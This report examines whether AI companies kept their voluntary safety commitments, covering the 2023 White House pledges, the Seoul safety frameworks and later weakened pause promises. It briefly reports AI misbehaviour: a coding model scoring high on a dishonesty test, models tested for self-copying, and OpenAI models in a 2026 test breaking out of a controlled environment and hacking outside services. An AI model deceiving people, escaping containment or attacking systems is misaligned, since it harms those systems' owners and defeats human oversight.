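In July 2023, seven AI companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple followed in July 2024. Most of what the companies promised happens out of public view, whereas a satellite can show whether a soy field used to be forest. The White House set up no system for monitoring the commitments.

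### What the companies promised

The companies committed to:

1. red-team their models, which means having people inside and outside the company attack a model to find out what harm it could do, for instance by helping to build biological weapons or by copying itself
2. share information about risks with other companies and with governments
3. protect unreleased model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from hackers and from their own staff
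4. reward outsiders who report flaws, for example through a "bug bounty"
5. mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them
6. publish reports on what their models can and can't do, what they are suitable for and how they did in safety tests
7. do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. use AI to work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and help students, workers and citizens to understand it

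None of these commitments has a deadline or a numerical target, so nobody can calculate a fulfilment rate. The first comes closest to having a deadline. It applies to "all major public releases of new models within scope", so each major release is an occasion to check whether companies are keeping it.

The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than the industry's current best, so a company slightly behind the leaders could have released one model after another without the promises ever applying. In September the White House changed the threshold to the company's own best model.

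Much of the wording is soft. Companies would "work toward" sharing information, and they committed only "generally" to protecting children. They would publish safety tests "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", an escape clause that only the company can judge. The commitments were to last until regulations covered the same issues. The Trump administration later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments stayed in place.

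### Turning the promises into 480 scores

The most thorough check is by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question based on a phrase from the original text. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores.

A "yes" required a document that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. The researchers searched model documentation, policies and blog posts by hand, then used an AI search tool to find more. For indicators about a particular model, they scored the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

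Two of the four researchers scored every indicator separately, giving a source and a quotation each time. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and all four settled the rest by discussion. The paper calls 75.6% substantial agreement, though about half the final answers were "yes", and two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time. The researchers also refined their criteria as disagreements came up during scoring. They published every score with its reason and source, so a critic can redo any of them.

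One indicator is whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, such as an employee who tries to steal model weights. Anthropic got a "yes" because its safety policy indicates that it has one. Meta got a "no" because it had said only that it intended to set one up. The distinction is fair, but nobody checked whether Anthropic's programme works, or whether Meta had started one without announcing it.

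The criteria were sometimes stricter than the promise. Microsoft published safety tests for its Phi-4 model but got a "no" because they didn't cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The criteria made no exception for results that would be irresponsible to publish, which the commitment allowed companies to withhold. Elsewhere the researchers were lenient. Meta got a "yes" for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

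### The results

Companies scored between 52% and 54% on average, depending on the version of the paper. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

The table is a fresh count of the indicator scores that Wang and colleagues published for each company.

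| Commitment | Average score | Indicator most companies met | Indicator fewest companies met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | Using outside testers (8 of 16) | Covering every listed risk (2) |
| Sharing information | 52% | Joining a forum (16) | Sharing with government (2) |
| Protecting model weights | 23%, or 17% with Palantir at zero | Securing the weights (5) | Detecting insider threats (2) |
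| Rewarding reports of flaws | 34% | Adding AI to an existing bounty (7) | Setting up a new bounty or prize (4) |
| Marking AI content | 92% | Marking images, among others (15) | Marking audio (14) |
| Public reporting | 64% | Describing capabilities (16) | Severe-risk tests; red-teaming results (5 each) |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Safety research (12) | Empowering trust and safety teams (2) |
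| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | Research on those problems (9) | Helping citizens understand AI (0) |

The 92% for marking AI content is misleading. Eight of the companies had flagship models that produce no sound or images, and the researchers automatically gave each the full four points. Including a few similar cases, 36 of the 255 points awarded were for indicators that did not apply to the company. Leaving those cases out lowers the overall average to 49% and Inflection's score from 37% to 27%.

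Some other points were easy to earn. All 16 companies met the indicator on joining a forum because all had joined the same government-founded consortium. Companies could also earn points by describing what their models can do, which is good advertising.

Public reporting is the only commitment a company breaks by staying silent, because it promised to publish. Only five companies had published tests for severe risks, and only five had published red-teaming results. These findings are stronger than most of the others, though the clause on responsible disclosure could excuse some of the gaps in safety testing.

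The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, much higher than the September signers, who averaged 44.6% in the conference version of the paper and 42.5% in another version. Wang and colleagues doubt that extra time explains the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months, and suggest that the commitments suited the first group's business better. Individual companies' scores support this explanation. The six July signers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced AI, took the top six places. Inflection, the only July signer outside the forum, scored about the same as the weaker September signers.

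The scores don't show whether the commitments changed the companies' behavior, because the researchers scored neither the companies as they were before signing nor similar companies that never signed.

### What the 17% for model weights measures

The study's best-known result is that the 16 companies averaged 17% for protecting model weights, with 11 of them scoring zero. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, so the 17% average would be alarming if it were accurate.

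The paper also gives the average as 23%, which includes points that Palantir did not earn. Five companies earned eight of the 48 possible points (three indicators for each of 16 companies), or 17%. The detailed scores also give Palantir all three of its points by default, because the researchers did not consider it a developer of frontier models. This raises the total to 11 points, or 23%. The other ten companies scored zero.

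A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public statement. A company may guard its weights well but not say so, because describing its defences could help an attacker. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness could weaken security, but argue that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably say more without putting themselves at risk. Anthropic had indicated that it has an insider-threat programme, a disclosure that seems unlikely to help a thief.

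This is a good argument that the companies' silence was unnecessary, but it doesn't show that their security was weak. Salesforce sells services for detecting insider threats, yet it got a zero because it didn't say it uses them for its own AI systems. IBM and Nvidia lost the point for the same reason. It would be surprising if none of the three protected itself with the kind of product it sells to others.

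Meta, IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI let anyone download the weights of their flagship models in the study, so a thief had little to gain by stealing them. The companies still had to protect those weights before release, as well as the weights of any models they kept private. The researchers excused Palantir from the commitment to protect weights, but not these four companies.

The scoring was also uneven. Anthropic lost the point for limiting staff access because its policy describes access controls without mentioning weights. Google got the same point, though the reason given for its score doesn't mention weights either.

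The 17% therefore measures how much companies had said about protecting weights. The 34% for rewarding reports of flaws is better evidence of inaction, because companies have to publicise a bounty for it to attract reports. Eight companies scored zero on that measure.

### What the researchers recommend

Wang and colleagues want future commitments to state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. They also want commitments to fit a company's role, since a promise to guard model weights means little to a company that trains no models. The commitments the White House secured in 2024 on image-based sexual abuse do this by giving Meta and Microsoft different obligations.

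Third, they recommend public verification, such as a report six months after signing in which each company lists what it has done about each promise. Anthropic already had a web page that matched its actions to its commitments, including those that companies made in Seoul in 2024. A page like this is still a self-report, but outsiders can dispute it point by point. The researchers disputed claims by two other companies. Meta had counted its published model documentation as sharing information, but the researchers gave credit only for information that wasn't already public. Salesforce had cited its bug bounty without saying whether it covered the company's AI systems.

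### What companies said when asked

Journalists can question companies that have published nothing. On the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signers what they had done, and all but Inflection answered. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less evidence of information sharing, public reporting and reporting of flaws by outsiders. Her findings largely agree with theirs, though both methods rely on what companies chose to say.

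Asking a company directly can also reveal what it has not published. The first commitment lists a model's ability to copy itself among the risks to test for. Wang and colleagues gave Meta no point for covering the full list, partly because they found no evidence of such tests. Treating that lack of evidence as a failure gave the right result in this case. In Transformer's 2024 article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a Meta spokesperson had already said that the company did not specifically test for self-replication. The spokesperson added that Meta did test whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which could be a precursor.

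The same article casts doubt on OpenAI's first place. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies, said that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for bounties because they judged that the programme did cover such problems, citing the company's 2023 announcement. If Stein-Perlman was right and OpenAI loses both points, its score falls to 77% and Anthropic leads with 80%.

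Stein-Perlman also thought that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, though often weakly. This sounds more generous than the average score of about 53%, but the commitments are vague enough to allow both views. He noted that a bounty excluding many kinds of model problem "arguably complies". Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) from their bounties, but each still got a point for including AI in its programme.

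Reporters can use sources that the scoring excluded. Transformer cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower said the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI still earned all three points for red-teaming, based mainly on its own report on o1, a later model. The researchers excluded press reports to treat companies equally, and they acknowledge that this lets companies control their own scores.

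Campaigners and researchers can make a refusal visible by publishing their questions. The Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute at New York University, published emails asking Amazon for a statement on its progress. It gave the company about four weeks to respond and said a report on all the signers would follow. Outside experts were unimpressed with the first year. Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan School of Information, saw "some good practices" but called for regulation.

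### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI executives signed a new voluntary accord at the White House. The six were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). All of their companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon, which scored well in the study, did not sign the new accord.

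The companies promised to put "robust internal controls" in place and to have an "independent external auditor" assess whether the controls were working. Each would also set up a board committee to study the auditors' reports. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the same three elements. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) also mentions protections against "unintended system access".

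In some ways the accord's promises are easier to check than those of 2023. Two coders would seldom disagree about whether a company has an outside auditor or a board committee, but they could easily disagree about whether it "empowers" its safety team. The accord also gives someone outside the company's staff the job of checking its internal practices. An auditor could examine how a company protects its model weights and report whether the protection works without revealing the details, which would avoid the secrecy problem with the 17% figure.

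But the 2026 promises are much vaguer than those of 2023 about what the controls are for. The 2023 text listed dangers companies had to test for and topics their public reports had to cover. "Robust internal controls" could mean almost anything, and an auditor who checks only whether a company's controls work may pass a company that chose undemanding ones. The wording that the Associated Press quotes also does not require a company to name its auditor, publish the findings or finish by a certain date. If the reports go only to the board, outsiders will know that an audit took place but not what it found. Brazilian slaughterhouses also hire their own auditors, but prosecutors there enforce the rules and publish each company's result.

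It was also unclear at the signing who would oversee the accord as a whole. Trump said he would name an overseer in the coming days, after consulting the industry, and spoke of a committee of about ten people. He also told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals have the expertise to spot each other's failings and a motive to expose them, but they would need access to each other's audits, which companies are unlikely to hand to a competitor.

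Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, "almost like a constitution, in a way". The text is more modest, saying that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Amodei said at the meeting that how to address AI's risks was "still under discussion".

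## The Seoul commitments: did AI companies publish the safety frameworks they promised?

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen AI companies each promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company tests its models for severe risks and what it does if a model proves too dangerous. Unlike the White House commitments, this promise had a deadline, which was the next AI summit, opening in Paris on 10 February 2025. Nine companies had published a framework by March 2025, and four appear never to have done so. The other three (xAI, IBM and Samsung) are harder to classify.

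### What the companies promised

The commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required each company to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced them. Each company also had to explain how it chose the thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. They could later change their approach if they publicly explained why. They also reaffirmed most of what the White House had asked for.

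Anyone can check whether a company published a document by a certain date and, if someone has kept the old version, whether it explained later changes. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, compares versions in this way. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it announced that it was removing hard unilateral commitments in general. *Silent Revision* notes that the announcement did not mention the removal of a promise to delete model weights in some circumstances.

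Checking other parts of the promise takes judgement. Under the commitments, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but experts can disagree about whether a threshold is clear enough to assess or strict enough to matter. Only people with inside knowledge can tell whether a company tested a model properly before release.

Companies may also withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. The commitments cover only frontier AI, defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so they may not apply to companies that have fallen behind, as under the first White House text.

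### Who published a framework

Four more companies joined after the summit. The UK government added new names to the pledge's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline.

The most widely used count of companies with published policies comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and proposed this kind of policy in 2023. The March 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve.

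| Status | Original sixteen | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Draft by March 2025, final version in August | xAI | |
| "Similar" document, not on METR's list | IBM, Samsung | |
| No framework found | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

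METR doesn't give publication dates, so a few of the eleven finished frameworks may have come out some weeks late. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind certainly met the deadline early, because METR had already compared their policies in August 2024.

The fulfilment rate for the original sixteen signers depends on which doubtful cases a tracker counts. It is 56% without xAI's draft, 63% with it, and 75% if the IBM and Samsung documents count too. Published counts of the missing frameworks differ because of the same two documents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signers had failed to publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six, and IBM and Samsung are not among them.

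The share of companies that have published a framework has not risen since the deadline, whereas with cage-free eggs the rate kept rising as late companies finished. METR listed the same twelve companies in December 2025, and so did Stelling and colleagues in a version of their paper revised in March 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety using evidence up to 3 June, found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework. It also urged Mistral to publish a full one. The six companies without a framework include all three Chinese signers, but also Mistral, which is French, and Inflection, which is American.

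### xAI's draft and final version

xAI responded to the deadline with an eight-page draft dated 10 February 2025. In it, xAI (2025) said the policy would apply only to future models "not currently in development", so it covered nothing the company had already built or was building. In place of thresholds, the draft had entries such as "X% (e.g. 15%)". xAI said it would set the real figures in a later version, which it planned to release within three months.

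Some of the draft's example limits were demanding. It suggested a limit of 15% on a test of practical virology, when the best language models already scored 35.4%. It suggested 65% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, on which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had scored 82.2%. A model as knowledgeable as its competitors would have needed safeguards that stopped it from answering to stay under such limits.

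The final version is dated 20 August, six months after the Seoul deadline. In it, xAI (2025) dropped the restriction to future models and set two firm conditions for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must lie less than half the time on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked neutrally. xAI still listed most of the tests of biological and hacking ability, but without limits on the scores. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the AI Lab Watch blog, calls the loss of these limits the biggest difference between the two versions.

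xAI also softened some of the wording. According to the draft, if the company learned of an imminent threat of serious harm, it "would immediately notify" law enforcement. In the final version it "may notify" them if it decides that this is warranted.

xAI had released Grok 4 in July, between the two versions. According to Stelling and colleagues, the model's results on hacking tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. The release did not break a promise, because the thresholds were only examples and the draft did not cover models already in development. But xAI had removed the thresholds by the time the policy took effect, so it never had to explain the result under its own policy.

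A register that allows only "published" or "not published" would be misleading here, because xAI met the deadline with a document that committed it to very little. A better entry would give both dates and mark the first version as a draft. In December, xAI (2025) replaced the August policy with a version that states compliance with a new California law on frontier AI, and xAI (2026) put another version into effect on 30 June.

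### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, runs the Seoul Commitment Tracker, which grades each of the original sixteen companies on how good its commitments are as written and, where there is evidence, on whether it has carried them out. In a press release nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the sixteen had failed to fulfil every component of the promise. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

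The Midas Project's phrase "failed to fulfil every component" evidently means that each of the ten companies fell short on at least one component, not that it met none of them. Its examples include Meta and xAI, which had both published documents. Only six of the original sixteen companies were missing from METR's list, so at least four of the ten must have published something that the Midas Project considered inadequate.

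In its framework, Meta promised some security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable". Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols in its framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. The Seoul text contains no exception for cost or for what competitors do.

The tracker's author described the grades as one opinionated view and advised readers not to take them too seriously. This is sensible, because the difference between a C and a B- depends on how much weight the grader gives to each weakness. The finding that some companies published no framework is much firmer than any of the grades. But people repeat a letter grade more readily than the caveat that came with it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, cites the tracker in its account of the Seoul commitments.

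### Grading the frameworks against other industries

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit focused on AI risk management, used a more detailed method. They scored all twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework that didn't mention a practice got 0%, one that partly addressed it got 25%, and one that met the highest standard got 100%. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

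One researcher first scored three of the four areas of risk management, another scored the fourth, and two more then reviewed all the scores. This is a weaker safeguard than having two people score separately, as in the White House study, but Stelling and colleagues likewise published a quotation and a reason for each of their 780 scores.

The table shows their overall scores alongside three elements that METR looked for in December 2025, all of which relate to what the companies promised in Seoul.

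| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
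| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

The six companies with all three elements also have the six highest scores, although Amazon and Microsoft tie before accounting for rounding. Checking whether certain clauses exist therefore gives much the same ranking as scoring 65 weighted criteria. A missing "Yes" doesn't prove a company broke its promise, because the Seoul text also allows other kinds of thresholds, such as those based on estimates of risk. Cohere's framework is the hardest to reconcile with the promise, since METR found neither capability thresholds nor conditions for stopping in it.

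The scores are low partly because the standard is high. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational and acknowledge that AI risk management is a young field. A framework combining the best score any company achieved on each criterion would get only 51%, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean it kept a third of its Seoul promise. The Midas Project judged the frameworks against what the companies had said they would do, while SaferAI judged them against what a nuclear operator might be expected to do. Both ranked Anthropic first and found the thresholds vague.

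The ranking below the top two is less certain. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. They also scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. They attribute the difference to having scored only the frameworks, while AI Lab Watch also considered what else the companies do.

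### The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had its framework in place before the deadline, but within weeks it faced a complaint about its conduct. On 25 March 2025 it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a model card, a document that describes a model and the tests its developers ran on it. Google called the release "experimental", but within days it had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, according to TIME.

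On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, said that the company had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when the model left the experimental stage. Fortune (2025) then asked whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had examined the model, but Google didn't answer. Google published a model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a short section on safety. On 28 April it added a 17-page document on specific tests, which mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

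In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They asked Google to publish safety reports on a set timeline and to name the testers of every new model. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its Seoul commitments and that outside testers, including the UK institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. It told TIME the names of three of the other testers, but said the institute had received the model only after its release.

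The complaint about lateness is weaker than it looks, because the Seoul text requires public transparency but sets no date for a report on a particular model. It also requires companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and Google says it did. The text doesn't define deployment, so Google could treat an experimental release as something less than deployment. The letter asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, a sensible definition that would have settled the matter if it had been agreed beforehand.

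Google's silence about its testers is harder to defend, because the companies had promised to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders help to assess their models. In *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, PauseAI, the activist group that published the letter, accuses Google of violating only the spirit of the promise to assess risks, but of explicitly violating the promise to explain outsiders' involvement. Google could answer that the promise concerns its general process and doesn't oblige it to list each model's testers. But it named several testers in August, and it has given no public reason for not doing so in April.

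PauseAI chose Google partly because Google DeepMind is based in London. Other companies had done similar things. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool. It published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that this was "not a frontier model". If so, the Seoul commitments would not cover it either. xAI released Grok 4 in July with no safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*), and had still not published one when the parliamentarians wrote their letter.

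### Publishing a framework and following it

Stelling and colleagues took every framework at face value. They conclude that without independent audits, outsiders can't tell a company that ignores a well-written policy from a careful company with a vague one. But sometimes a company publishes enough to suggest that it broke its own rules.

xAI did so a week after it finished its framework. It released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9% for dishonesty on MASK, well above the limit of 50%. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. The sentence that sets the limit makes no such exception.

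Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, describes a less clear-cut case at OpenAI. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for hacking ability. Critics said that under OpenAI's framework, this rating required safeguards to prevent the model itself from acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. Nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to settle the question before the release.

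Google's dispute that month was over which model it had released. Its framework requires new tests after a "material increase in performance", and an updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the earlier tests applied, and later said that Google had also run more tests. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start, but only Google can confirm that.

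Critics could raise all three cases because the companies had published specific rules and at least some test results. Vaguer frameworks make it harder to check whether a company has kept to them. Cohere's framework, for example, contains no capability threshold, so nobody could show that the company had exceeded one.

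## Promises to pause AI development, and how they were changed

The most demanding rule in the early safety frameworks was a promise to pause training or hold back a release if a model reached a dangerous level of ability before the company had the right safeguards ready. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023, before companies were asked at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks, and dropped it in February 2026. OpenAI loosened its rules in 2025.

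Anthropic called its rules "if-then" commitments and grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. If a model could help people make dangerous weapons, for example, Anthropic had to add stricter protections against misuse and theft. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a comparison of the old and new policies by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't add those protections in time. The promise applied whatever other companies did.

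The table compares the wording. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original clause, and AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarises OpenAI's first framework.

| Company | Earlier promise | Revised promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures can't keep up | 2026: on the safety standards it recommends for the whole industry, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
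| OpenAI | 2023: limits on developing or releasing a model, depending on its level of risk | 2025: "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards" |

### What Anthropic dropped and what it kept

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks every developer should do. The strictest standards are now in the second group. Under them, a developer should make a strong argument that its models won't contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic says it will try to advance these standards, but it no longer promises to stop if it can't meet them.

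Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. Anthropic will delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will also delay if all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures and it has not yet matched them. The promise doesn't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the situation that worries Anthropic most. The company warns that it often won't know which situation it is in.

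In return, Anthropic agreed to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks other companies' models already pose, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report. Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress towards them.

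Anthropic justified the change mainly by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". According to Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that an executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

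Anthropic (2026) gave two further reasons in its announcement. The first was that its thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The second was that a single company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards. The research organisation RAND had described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

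These reasons are weaker without the argument about competition. When test results were unclear, Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards anyway, and it could have continued to do so. If a safeguard was impossible, the old policy was to pause. Anthropic's objection to a long pause was that its competitors wouldn't pause too.

### OpenAI's exception for rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI won't release a model that reaches High until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. An internal advisory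 group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership can reject them.

This version introduced the exception for rivals. As quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

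Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out the exception. Of the four conditions, the promise to acknowledge an adjustment is the easiest for outsiders to check, but only if they learn of the adjustment some other way. OpenAI would judge the other three itself. Still, the exception is narrower than Anthropic's later revision, because it applies only after a rival has released a risky system, whereas Anthropic gave up its promise because it expected rivals to do so.

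### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the AI Safety Index, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally. The institute said its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quotes the phrase as "moving the goalposts".

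The evidence against Google DeepMind and Meta is thinner than against the other two. The index's key findings don't include the wording that either company changed. The institute advises Google DeepMind to reverse "the backsliding on pause commitments", but its main recommendations for Meta don't mention pausing. Both companies' frameworks still had conditions for halting development when METR checked in December 2025, though Google's adoption of its protocols might depend on its rivals. According to Semafor, Google DeepMind's chief executive has given much the same reason as Anthropic's, suggesting that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

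For the index, seven outside reviewers used 37 indicators to grade nine companies in six areas. The Future of Life Institute averaged the reviewers' grades and kept the individual ones confidential. The table shows the published results.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade in winter 2025 | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
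| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded | F |

Anthropic dropped its pause promise between the two editions, yet its overall grade stayed the same. It also got the highest grade for its safety framework, even though the institute's first recommendation to the company was to reverse the change. Someone who followed only the grades would not have noticed the change. The grades cover much more than this one clause, and Anthropic's framework may still be better than its rivals'.

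A small difference in score can change a company's letter grade. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. xAI scored 0.65, just short of a D-.

The Future of Life Institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and several reviewers share its concerns, according to Axios. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff". Reviewers who believe the industry should slow down will probably judge the loss of a pause promise more harshly than others would. The finding that Anthropic and OpenAI weakened their promises does not depend on the reviewers' views, since anyone can check it by comparing the texts.

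The grades depend more on the reviewers' judgement. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies whose customers can download and adapt their models and add their own safety controls. Alibaba and the three companies with failing grades, including Mistral, didn't answer the institute's survey, so the reviewers had less information about them.

### When OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best evidence that companies will still hold back. During a test in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

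OpenAI partially paused training in August 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company confirmed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold then, while smaller runs continued.

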